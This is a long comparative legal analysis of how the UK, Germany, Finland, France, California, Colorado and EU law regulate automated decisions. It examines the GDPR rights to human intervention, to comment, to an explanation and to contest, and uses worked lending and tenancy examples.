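The guidance on AI and automated decisions was still not final in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that a final version would follow in the summer. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

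The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. The statute is already in force, but until the code takes effect, deployers have only a draft of it, which may change.

The draft, as quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Its most useful part may be what it requires deployers to tell people. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires a deployer to explain the particular decision, not just repeat the general description of its system from its privacy notice. For a loan, the applicant may need to know which data the system used, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified. An applicant who is told only that her score was too low has little reason to suspect a mistake, but if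 she learns that an unpaid debt from 2023 counted against her, she can see that the debt isn't hers.

The draft also distinguishes human involvement during a decision from human intervention afterwards at the person's request. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person cannot initiate them. The deployer must act on a request within a month, or within three months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. That may be soon enough for some applicants, but not for one whose boiler has broken down.

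A permission that depends on safeguards works only if deployers realise they owe those safeguards. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers and Partners, many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions will not tell rejected candidates that they can ask for human review. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but British law has not removed the old difficulty of telling automated decisions from human ones.

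### Germany: claims that an insurer pays in full

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act applies only to claims under insurance contracts. An insurer may decide a claim automatically if it grants everything the claimant asked for. It may also decide automatically, even against the claimant, if it applies binding rules on payment for medical treatment, such as the official schedule of doctors' fees.

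Suppose a motorist damages the car of another driver, who claims €1,200 from the motorist's insurer. She has no contract with this insurer, so it can't easily use the contract exemption. Under section 37, the insurer's system can pay her the full €1,200 the same day. If the system proposes only €900, the section 37 exemption no longer applies, and a person must take part in the decision unless the insurer has another ground.

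This shows how a legislature can keep most of the speed of automation and still require prior review for people who might lose out. It is also some evidence that Article 22 covers favourable decisions, since insurers would otherwise not need statutory permission to pay claims in full.

The rule on medical fees allows automated refusals because a fee schedule leaves little to interpret. If a doctor charges €180 for a treatment and the schedule allows €150, the system can cut the reimbursement. The insurer must then let the patient request human intervention, comment on the decision and contest it, and must tell her about these rights by the time it tells her about the cut. But German doctors may charge more for an unusually difficult treatment if they give reasons, and someone has to judge whether the reasons are good. An insurer that automated this judgement would be stretching the exemption,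 because it would be doing more than applying a fixed rule.

### Public authorities in Germany, Finland and France

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a public authority to fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the authority has no discretion or latitude in assessing the case. A computer may therefore apply a fixed rule, such as calculating a fee from a table, but not decide whether someone's hardship justifies waiving the fee.

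Germany's Fiscal Code allows tax offices to assess returns automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. If a taxpayer writes an explanation in the field provided for it on the return, that counts as such a reason. She can trigger prior human review by pointing out something unusual, such as a large medical expense. The tax offices' risk filters must also send a sufficient number of randomly selected returns to officials.

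General rules have a common weakness, which is that the legislature can't know which returns are unusual. The free-text field is a simple way to address this because the taxpayer often does know. The field doesn't help her if she hasn't noticed the unusual fact, such as a wrong figure that her employer reported.

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. An authority may automate a decision that needs no case-by-case consideration, or one where an official has already considered the points that need it. People must have drawn up the decision rules in advance, which excludes models that learn rules from old cases. The affected person must be able to request a free administrative review by an official, unless the decision gave her what she wanted. The authority must also tell her that it decided the matter automatically.

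Finnish authorities must also adopt each automated process by a formal decision, so a person approves the rules before they apply to anyone. Like any check at the design stage, this can catch a wrong rule, such as a benefit formula that ignores a type of income the law protects, but not a wrong fact in one claimant's file.

France has kept its ban on automated court decisions but has allowed more automation in public administration since a law of June 2018. Senators had challenged the bill before the Constitutional Council, arguing that authorities would give up their own judgement and apply rules written by self-learning algorithms. The Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 because of the conditions attached to it.

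The authority must state in its decision that it used an algorithm and, if the affected person asks, explain the algorithm's main features to her. If it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone. The affected person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely solely on the algorithm to decide the appeal. The algorithm may not use sensitive data.

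The Council also required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain in detail how the algorithm was applied to the person. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

The French conditions would allow some models that Finland excludes. Suppose a benefits office fitted a formula to old records, as the invented lender did, and then froze it. In Finland, the office would struggle to show that people wrote the rules. In France, it could use the formula if the office could explain it and approved every later change. Finland's test is easier to apply, and the French one depends on how good an explanation a court demands.

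### California: the deployer chooses

California's privacy regulator has given people a right to opt out of automated technology in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work, pay and healthcare. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but Rijo notes that the duties on automated decisions apply only from 1 January 2027. Businesses must also give notice before using the technology, according to National Law Review. The rules treat technology as automated decision-making only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

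A business doesn't have to let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. According to National Law Review, the business must designate someone to analyse the system's output and any other information relevant to changing the decision. The business can therefore choose to provide human review only after the decision, and only to people who ask for it.

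These rules would mostly not apply to the invented lender, because California's privacy statute exempts data covered by the federal law on financial privacy. Suppose instead that a large property company receives 20,000 applications for flats a year and its system rejects 8,000. If the company offers an opt-out and 10% of applicants use it, staff must decide 2,000 applications. With an appeal used by 5% of rejected applicants, staff would review only 400, so most companies would choose the appeal.

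An appeal protects a rental applicant far less than an opt-out does. If she opts out, a person considers her application while the flat is still empty. If she appeals, the company may agree that it confused her with someone else, but only after another family has moved in. The regulations require a reviewer with power to overturn the decision, but overturning it does little for her once the flat is taken. A better exception would require the company to hold the flat during a short appeal or offer her a comparable flat.

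The hiring exception goes further. National Law Review reports that employers and colleges don't have to offer an opt-out from automated admission or hiring decisions if, broadly, they use the system only to assess how well someone would perform and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected candidate may therefore have neither the opt-out nor the appeal, and evidence that the system works in general replaces any human consideration of her application.

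### Colorado: review if it is commercially reasonable

In May 2026 Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the replacement, which lets people ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an unfavourable decision about matters such as a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit. The deployer must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of the decision. People can also correct false data about themselves.

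Colorado's law covers any technology that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes it. The right to have a decision reconsidered therefore doesn't depend on whether it was solely automated, which is the hardest question in Article 22 of the GDPR. An applicant whose loan officer relied on a score can ask for this, whereas under the GDPR she would first have to show that the officer played only a token part.

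However, deployers owe human review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The 2024 Act had required human review on appeal if it was technically feasible. Colorado has thus replaced an exception for impossibility with one for cost, which applies to review after the decision.

At 20 minutes each and €40 an hour, 600 reviews a year would cost the lender about €8,000. It could hardly call that commercially unreasonable, though a small firm with a cheap system and no trained staff has a better argument. Only the attorney general enforces the new law, so affected people can't sue under it to test such claims. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a deployer 60 days to fix a correctable violation.

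As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) required the human reviewer to have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer also had to consider the available primary evidence and could not "default to the system output". That prohibition directly addresses automation bias, though it would be hard to prove that a reviewer who agreed with the system had merely deferred to it. The legislature amended the bill before passing it.

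The duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general has until the same date to adopt detailed rules on what deployers must tell people after an unfavourable decision.

### Platform work: no exchange for the worst decisions

The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 protects ride-hailing drivers, couriers and others who work through digital platforms, whether or not they count as employees. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. A platform can't avoid this requirement by asking workers to consent, by showing that automation is necessary for the contract or by offering a generous appeal.

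The directive still gives workers rights after the decision. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. These rights add to the requirement that a human make the decision. The platform may automate less harmful decisions, such as which driver gets a trip, but must explain them and review them on request.

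The strongest argument for this rule is that a driver who loses access to the app loses his income at once. The strongest argument against it is that a human must now suspend the account even when fraud calls for quick action, such as when a stolen account starts taking bookings at three in the morning. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees. A large platform can afford that, but a local delivery service with 40 couriers can't. Its manager could probably handle the few cases by phone, though. The platform could also take a milder step, such as asking the driver to confirm his identity before the next trip, if that didn't amount to restricting the account.

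The directive doesn't define how much thought a person must give a decision for it to count as human. An employee who confirms 300 suspensions an hour would satisfy the directive's wording but hardly its purpose. Other parts of Article 10 help a little, since they require the people who oversee the system to have the training and authority to override it, and bar the platform from punishing them for doing so. Regulators could also apply the test they already use under Article 22 and ask what the employee considered.

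Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, because directives bind states. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Article 22 also applies in the meantime, as Uber's Dutch fine shows.

### Deciding for the whole class

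The main practical argument for a general rule is that it gives certainty. Under Article 22, a lender may not learn for years whether a court accepts its claim that automation is necessary, but a German insurer that pays a claim in full already knows that it may automate the decision. A general rule also treats competitors alike, so a cautious lender doesn't lose business to one that takes a bolder view of the law. British law gives less certainty than it seems to, because deployers must still work out which decisions are significant and solely automated, and the employers the ICO spoke to often hadn't done so.

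General rules also suit large numbers of decisions. A tax authority that assesses millions of returns can't sensibly justify each automated assessment separately. A legislature can study a whole sector, compare the harm of mistakes with the cost of review and hear from the people affected. But this advantage depends on the legislature doing the study, and a permission that covers nearly every sector, as Britain's does, can't rest on a careful comparison for each one.

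Critics of general permissions object that nobody considers the individual case. A legislature may conclude that consumer loans carry little risk on average, but this doesn't help a freelancer who is far more likely than average to be wrongly refused, or an applicant with someone else's debt in her file. Once the law permits automation, neither can argue that her case needed human review beforehand.

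Defenders can answer that every law treats people as members of a class. That is true, but it doesn't favour automation, because the Platform Work Directive is just as general as the British rule and still requires a person to consider each suspension. Defenders can also answer that the later rights exist to deal with individuals, but this depends on whether people use those rights in time, which a rejected tenant in California may be unable to do.

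Permissions can also outlast the facts that justified them. A legislature might approve automated benefit decisions at a time when the software applies twelve written rules, and the authority might later replace that software with a model nobody can explain. Finland and France guard against this by limiting the kind of system an authority may use. Britain relies instead on general data protection duties and the regulator.

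The objection is weakest when the cases in a class are alike and the law lets a person review unusual ones. Germany's tax rule meets both conditions, since most returns follow fixed rules and a taxpayer can ask for an official's attention before the assessment. A rule that covers every loan, job and tenancy meets neither, but it would be easier to defend if applicants could flag an unusual circumstance on the form and get a human decision before a refusal.

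The table compares the main rules. Its last column lists decisions for which the deployer can't offer later rights instead of human involvement.

| Law | Default | What unlocks automation | What the person gets | What can never be exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Articles 22A–22D | Permitted | Four safeguards; extra conditions for sensitive data | Information, comment, human intervention, contest | Decisions relying on recognised legitimate interests |
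| Germany, insurance claims | Prohibited | Full payment, or binding medical fee rules | The three substitute rights if the insurer cuts a medical claim | Nothing absolute; other cuts need another exemption |
| Germany, administration (section 35a) | Prohibited | A specific law | The usual administrative remedies | Decisions involving discretion or latitude |
| Finland, administration | Prohibited | Rules written by people and a formal adoption decision | Free review by an official | Matters in which no official has considered the points that need judgement |
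| France, administration | Prohibited | An algorithm the authority controls and can explain | Notice, explanation, appeal beyond the algorithm | Decisions using sensitive data or uncontrolled self-learning |
| California | Permitted, with an opt-out | A human appeal instead of the opt-out, or a hiring exception | Opt-out or appeal, sometimes neither | Nothing |
| Colorado | Permitted | No condition beforehand | Notice, correction, human review if commercially reasonable | Nothing |
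| EU Platform Work Directive | Human decision for serious harm | Nothing for those decisions | Written reasons and review within two weeks | Restriction, suspension, termination and equivalent harm |

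## Human intervention on request and the right to comment

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives an applicant two rights that are easy to confuse. The right to human intervention means that, if she asks, a person with the power to change the decision must examine it. The right to comment, which the GDPR calls the right "to express his or her point of view", lets her put her own facts and arguments to the deployer, so that the person examining the decision has them.

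The article defines neither right, and it doesn't expressly require the person who intervenes to read the comments. A lender could therefore claim to offer both by having a clerk reread old files and by collecting comments through a web form that nobody reads. But the article also requires the safeguards to be "suitable", and it is hard to call the right to comment a suitable safeguard if the comments go unread.

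### What each right adds

Suppose a clerk at the invented lender reviews a refusal with only the data the model used. She may notice that the software treated a monthly salary as a yearly one. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives a similar example, in which an algorithm flags a very high amount as possible fraud and a person sees at once that someone misplaced a comma. But when a credit report lists a stranger's debt by mistake, it usually looks just like the applicant's own. If nothing in the file contradicts it, even a careful clerk will confirm the refusal.

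The lender could instead let applicants comment without a human reviewer, by correcting their data online and having the model run again. An applicant who proves that the debt isn't hers would get her loan within minutes. This only works for facts the model has a field for. If she missed two payments because her employer went bankrupt and paid her wages late, the model still counts two missed payments.

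Suppose 600 refused applicants ask a lender for a review each year, and the lender wrongly refused 120 of them. In 30 of these cases, the mistake is visible in the file but the applicant doesn't know about it. In 60, the applicant can supply a correction that the model can process. In the other 30, the applicant has an explanation that only a person can weigh. A clerk who reads only the file can correct 30 refusals, and an online form that reruns the model can correct 60. A clerk who also reads the applicants' comments can correct all 120.

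### From notice to answer

An applicant can request human intervention only if she knows that her refusal was automated. Deployers must usually disclose automated decisions when they collect the data. The GDPR doesn't expressly require them to repeat this in the refusal, and the rights they must tell people about include access and correction but not human intervention. Recital 71 mentions "specific information" for the affected person without saying when she should get it. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five were unaware of the right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

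The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires a lender that rejects a consumer loan application to tell the applicant without delay that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026.

Next, she needs the reasons for the refusal. The GDPR lets her request them, but the deployer has a month to reply, and a request for human review can take another month. A lender that includes its main reasons in the refusal saves her the first wait.

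A refused applicant also needs a way to request human intervention. The GDPR requires deployers to make it easy to exercise this right and, as a rule, to charge nothing, but it doesn't prescribe a form or an email address. The lender has a reason to make the request process hard to find, because reviews take staff time. If a link in the refusal led 5% of refused applicants to request a review, clerks who spent 20 minutes on each would need 500 hours a year. If the lender mentioned the right only in its privacy notice and 0.5% asked, they would need 50 hours.

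The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines require that the request reach someone who can change the decision, and that this person thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. After the SCHUFA judgment, it may be unclear whether this person should work for the credit agency or the bank. A clerk at the agency can correct the score but can't grant the loan. A clerk at the bank can grant the loan but may not know how the agency calculated the score, so the applicant may have to ask both.

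It is also unclear how far the reviewer must look for facts that the applicant didn't mention. A review that depends entirely on her letter favours people who write well. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that a reviewer may sometimes need to contact the person about an unusual or missing entry, but warns that questions can also be a burden.

The consumer credit directive bars lenders from using health data to assess creditworthiness, so an applicant who explains that she missed payments because of an illness may be giving the lender information it isn't allowed to use. A cautious reviewer could accept that the missed payments had a temporary cause and check her current income, without recording a diagnosis, but it is uncertain whether this would satisfy the directive.

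As in Britain, the deployer has a month to respond, or at most three, and must announce any extension during the first month. The GDPR's wording applies this limit to information on the "action taken", so a lender might argue that it only has to report within a month that a review is under way. The extension for complex requests suggests otherwise, since a deployer would hardly need three months to confirm that it had started. The refusal normally stands in the meantime.

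Finally, the applicant gets an answer. If the deployer takes no action, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. If it does review the decision, the GDPR doesn't specify how fully it must respond to her comments. A reply such as "We have reviewed your application and our decision is unchanged" doesn't show her whether anyone read them. A better reply would state whether the lender accepted that the debt wasn't hers, what else it considered, and why the result did or didn't change.

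### What a reviewer needs

The most detailed guidance on reviewers comes from two regulators. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation text on meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and the final version that July. The final version keeps the consultation text's four headings (people, technology, process and governance), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions.

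Neither document sets a legal standard for review on request. The Dutch guidance is mainly about people who take part before a decision, so it helps to assess whether their involvement is merely token. The consultation text describes its advice as also relevant to Article 22(3), though not written for that purpose. The EDPS offers its checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of compliance. Still, a clerk who reviews a refusal on request needs much the same conditions as one who reviews it before it is issued.

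The reviewer needs authority that she can use in practice. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, a manager sees at once that an automatic alert about underperformance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change anything in the system. In another, from Poland, a handbook for staff at public employment offices stated that the system recorded every change they made, including corrections to data. They feared punishment for mistakes and rarely departed from the algorithm's result. The EDPS suggests writing the power to override into the job description and letting staff halt the whole system, without reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault.

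If a clerk overturns an automated refusal and the loan later defaults, her mistake is visible. If she confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody finds out. A lender that counts only defaults against its clerks therefore encourages them to confirm refusals.

**Competence** requires knowledge of both lending and the system. The Dutch regulator expects reviewers to know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, which inputs matter most and how often it makes mistakes. An Austrian administrative court has required deployers to train and instruct staff so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. If no one person has both kinds of knowledge, the Dutch regulator suggests using a team. A small lender could have an experienced loan officer decide, with a technician on call to explain what the model did.

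There is no correct amount of time per case. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during reviews. At 20 minutes each, the lender's 600 requests take 200 hours a year, or less than an hour per working day, so it can easily spend longer on difficult cases. The risk is that a manager gives the reviews to someone in the call centre who has a target for calls answered.

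The reviewer also needs more information than the model used, but not everything at once. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a reviewer can't do much with hundreds of data points, or with a risk score of 0.5 and nothing to compare it with. She needs the applicant's comments, the documents behind the main entries and a way to correct those entries.

**Independence** from the first result is harder to arrange. People tend to hold on to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and the Dutch regulator warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how the reviewer reads everything after it. The EDPS, however, includes confidence scores among the things a system should display. The clerk could follow both pieces of advice by reading the file and the comments and writing down her own view before seeing the score.

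Even then, she knows the system refused the applicant, because otherwise there would be nothing to review. The lender could mix in files from applicants the system approved. The Dutch regulator recommends something similar for staff who check people an algorithm has flagged, so that they can't assume every file is suspicious. Adding 200 approved files to the 600 requests would take another 67 hours a year.

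For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, the EDPS wants more than one person to check independently, with a set procedure for disagreements. That seems excessive for a washing-machine loan but reasonable for a decision that could make someone lose their home. The EDPS also warns that a system that often needs human correction shouldn't be used until it is fixed. If clerks reverse 120 of the 600 refusals they review on request, the lender should find out whether the 120 have a common cause. It shouldn't conclude that 20% of all its refusals are wrong, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to ask for a review.

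PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation asked the regulator to clarify the legal status of its guidance. They also objected that some algorithms are virtually impossible to follow, so a reviewer can't assess them.

### Why comment depends on explanation

An applicant can request human intervention without knowing why she was refused, but she needs to know the reason to comment usefully. If she was refused because of a debt that belongs to someone else, but believes the reason was her income, she will send payslips and the clerk will not learn about the error.

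The main judgment on this point is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The only score she had seen contradicted the refusal, so she had little basis for commenting on the decision.

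In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency owed her a proper explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, concluded that the agency had already done enough, so she sued again. An expert appointed by the second court proposed that the agency disclose the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was true.

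The CJEU chose a different standard, under which the deployer must explain the procedure and principles it applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty applies even when the system is complicated. The Court said the explanation is mainly meant to enable people to comment on a decision and contest it, because those rights would not fully protect them if they did not first understand the reasons for the decision.

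For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed this kind of explanation, which takes little work to produce and is easy to understand. But the deployer can choose which change to describe. Suppose a lender requires an 85% estimated chance of repaying, and an applicant is rated at 80%, partly because of a recorded debt that isn't hers. She would be rated at 86% with another €400 of monthly income, and at 91% without the debt. If the lender mentions only the income, she will conclude that she earns too little and give up, when she could have challenged the debt had she been told about it.

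Both statements are true, but only the second lets her correct the mistake. A lender should therefore begin with the entries that counted most against her, then list the other data it used. The CJEU points out that she can also use the ordinary right of access to get a copy of her data and check whether they are correct.

An automated decision can be wrong even when the data are correct, because the rule itself is wrong. PPC Land describes a case from Finland in which a man asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got a loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. He had no false entry to correct, but with the explanation he could argue discrimination, which he could not have done by sending in more documents.

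The Dutch regulator turned the judgment into practical advice in draft guidelines of April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the regulator expects deployers to give everybody a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a personal one on request. The personal explanation covers the data used, the weight of each factor in that decision, and intermediate steps such as scores. The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation.

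Some techniques estimate how much each input contributed to a complex model's result, but the regulator's draft cites a study which found that none yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. The regulator sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models. It expects deployers to find out before launch whether they will be able to explain their decisions, so the duty to explain decisions afterwards also limits which models they can choose.

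### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets prevented it from telling CK more. The data protection authority or court that receives such a claim must see the disputed information, weigh the interests and decide how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

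This prevents the deployer from judging its own claim, but it is so slow that few people would go through it to write a better letter to a lender. In a dispute about a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling.

In most cases, a lender shouldn't have to reveal trade secrets to explain a decision. Its exact weights may be valuable to a competitor, but it can tell an applicant that an unpaid debt from 2023 lowered her score without disclosing them. Under the Dutch draft, which follows the same approach, a deployer with a genuine secret must still explain as much as it can, and tell the person that it has left something out and why. According to PPC Land, it must also tell her that she can complain to the regulator and go to court.

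### Explanations when a person made the decision

The GDPR rights described so far apply only to solely automated decisions, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a deployer's employee takes on the basis of a system's output. The system must be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, other than those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

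If a recruiter rejects a candidate after reading an AI system's ranking and seriously considering her application, Article 22 doesn't apply, because a person made the decision. Under Article 86, the candidate can find out that the system ranked her low and that the recruiter gave weight to this. But the article doesn't give her the rights that this explanation is supposed to support, such as the right to reply or to have someone else look at the application.

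For a solely automated loan refusal, Article 86 adds little, since it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the main rules on Annex III systems now start in December 2027, while provisions that the legislature did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

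The consumer credit directive gives borrowers more than the GDPR does. Even if a lender's assessment only "involves" automated processing, the applicant has a right to human intervention, which the directive defines as an explanation, a chance to comment, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive combines safeguards that the GDPR lists separately into one right, and makes the explanation part of it.

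The Dutch regulator doubts that these rights are needed. In *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026), its opinion on the Dutch rules implementing the directive, it observed that the rights largely repeat the GDPR in slightly different words. Because the SCHUFA judgment treats automated credit assessments as decisions under Article 22, the regulator feared confusion about lenders' duties. It advised the government to delete the provision or explain how the two laws fit together.

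Explaining how the directive's provision relates to Article 22 of the GDPR is better than deleting it, because the two overlap only partly. If a loan officer reads a score, studies the file and refuses the loan for reasons of her own, the decision is not solely automated. The GDPR then gives the applicant no right to human intervention, but the directive still does. Deleting the provision would take that right away from borrowers whom Article 22 doesn't cover.

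### Whether another AI system may do the reviewing

A lender can't meet these requirements by having a second AI system answer the 600 requests, because Article 22(3) requires *human* intervention and the consumer credit directive refers to human assessment. This is true even though current language models can read a letter, compare it with a bank statement and write a courteous reply in seconds. If the second system confirmed the refusal by itself, it would also arguably have made another solely automated decision, which would give the applicant a new right to ask for a human.

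The lender may still use AI to help the reviewer. A system could request missing documents from the applicant, flag that the address on the debt doesn't match the applicant's, or find the relevant page in a long bank statement. The reviewer should read the applicant's own words as well as any summary. If she reads only the summary and it leaves out the bankrupt employer, she will decide without knowing about it, and neither she nor the applicant will notice the omission.

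The lender could go further and let the second system reverse refusals but never confirm them. If an applicant proves that the debt isn't hers and her corrected score passes the threshold, she gets the loan at once. A clerk reviews all other requests. German law already has a similar rule for insurance claims. For the lender, this could settle most of the 60 requests that depend on a simple correction and leave the clerks more time for the rest. The lender would bear the risk of forged documents.

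Supporters of AI review can fairly reply that a good system may be more patient and consistent than a tired clerk. It could also check all 30,000 refusals before they go out, which the lender may be unwilling to pay people to do. This extra check could help many applicants who would never have asked for a review.

A second automated system is a weak replacement for a human reviewer in several ways. If it relies on the same credit report, it will count the same stranger's debt. A bias against freelancers, or a tendency to respond to certain phrases in a letter, will affect every request it handles, whereas a clerk's prejudice affects only her own files. Its written reasons are also an unreliable account of how it reached its answer. The Dutch draft rejects asking a language model to explain itself, because the model can't inspect its own parameters or training. If asked why the square root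 of 9 is 3, the model can reply that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens admits that people can't fully explain their own judgements either, and its list of what humans contribute, from empathy to conscience, is vague. Responsibility is a more concrete difference between human and automated review. A regulator can ask the clerk who confirmed a refusal what she read and whether she felt free to disagree, and her employer can retrain her or take her off the work. If a second system reviewed the refusal instead, the lender would have to answer for a review that none of its employees had carried out.

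## The right to contest and a real chance of revision

A lender can provide human intervention without giving the applicant much chance of changing the decision. For example, a clerk might open the file, see that the model ran as designed and confirm the refusal. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists the right to contest separately from the right to human intervention, so the right to contest must require more than this.

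Contesting means challenging a decision on stated grounds, such as "that debt isn't mine". The deployer must answer those grounds, and whoever answers must have the power to replace the decision. Without a duty to answer, many people won't bother to contest a decision. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that some social media users who had not appealed against moderation decisions said they expected no response. In 2026, Kenya's data regulator explicitly required that a challenge reach a person who can reverse the outcome, according to PPC Land (2026).

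The GDPR doesn't define "contest". Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, traces the word to a stage of Roman lawsuits at which the two sides defined their dispute before witnesses. He concludes that the deployer must run something like a small hearing, in which the person can argue her case, bring evidence and get an impartial decision. The Latin origin is weak evidence of what EU legislators meant in 2016. Sarra's comparison with Article 21 is more persuasive. Article 21 lets people object to the use of their data, whereas Article 22(3) lets them contest the outcome. An applicant can accept that the lender was entitled to use her data and automate the decision, and still argue that it should have granted the loan.

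### What scholars disagree about

Marco Almada, in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), argues that deployers must design systems for contest at every stage, so that people can challenge a system's assumptions before it harms anyone. At a minimum, Almada says, people need an effective way to get a human to intervene. Sarra thinks this makes contesting too much like human intervention, and warns that once a clerk has reviewed a refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, so a lender could argue that the applicant's rights under Article 22 have ended. On that argument, if proof that the debt wasn't hers arrived the day after the clerk confirmed the refusal, she would be too late to contest it. Sarra avoids this by reading the rights as a series of steps, in which using one does not remove the next. That reading fits the compensating purpose of paragraph 3.

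Emre Bayamlıoğlu treats the right to contest as the core remedy of Article 22. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* bases what deployers must disclose on what people need in order to contest a decision. An earlier paper, *On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions* (2018), lists what should be open to challenge: the input data, the norms built into the system, the context and consequences of the decision, and who is accountable for it. A refused borrower could dispute the debt in her file, the model's low estimate for freelancers or the 85% threshold. She could also argue that the lender ignored how a refusal would affect her, or that the credit agency should be held accountable for the decision.

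A lender would reply that the threshold is a business decision and that nobody has a right to a loan. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) help assess this reply by distinguishing laws that give people only a procedure for contesting from laws that also establish what a person is entitled to. They also distinguish precise rules, with deadlines and set forms, from broad standards that leave the details to others. Article 22(3) is mostly a broad procedural standard. The American Fair Credit Billing Act, one of their comparisons, is much more specific. It defines billing errors, gives cardholders 60 days to dispute one in writing and requires the card issuer to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. In the meantime, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report it as overdue.

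The applicant's best grounds therefore rest on some other rule, such as the GDPR's requirement that data be accurate, discrimination law, or the lender's own published criteria. If she argues only that an 80% threshold would be wiser than 85%, the lender has to answer her but doesn't have to agree.

Kaminski and Urban also disagree with American proposals that rely on audits and impact assessments instead of individual rights. They want individual rights as well. An audit can lead to a correction that helps hundreds of people who never ask for a review, but a wronged applicant has a claim to an answer however accurate the system is on average.

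### Deciding again

Suppose a letting agency's software rejects a tenant because her salary is below the agency's minimum. She contests the rejection and explains that her parents will guarantee the rent. A reviewer who checks only for obvious errors would find none, because her salary is too low. If the reviewer instead had to decide afresh whether the agency should let the flat to her, he would have to consider the guarantee. Under the narrower review, she would lose even if the agency gave her full reasons and held the flat for her in the meantime.

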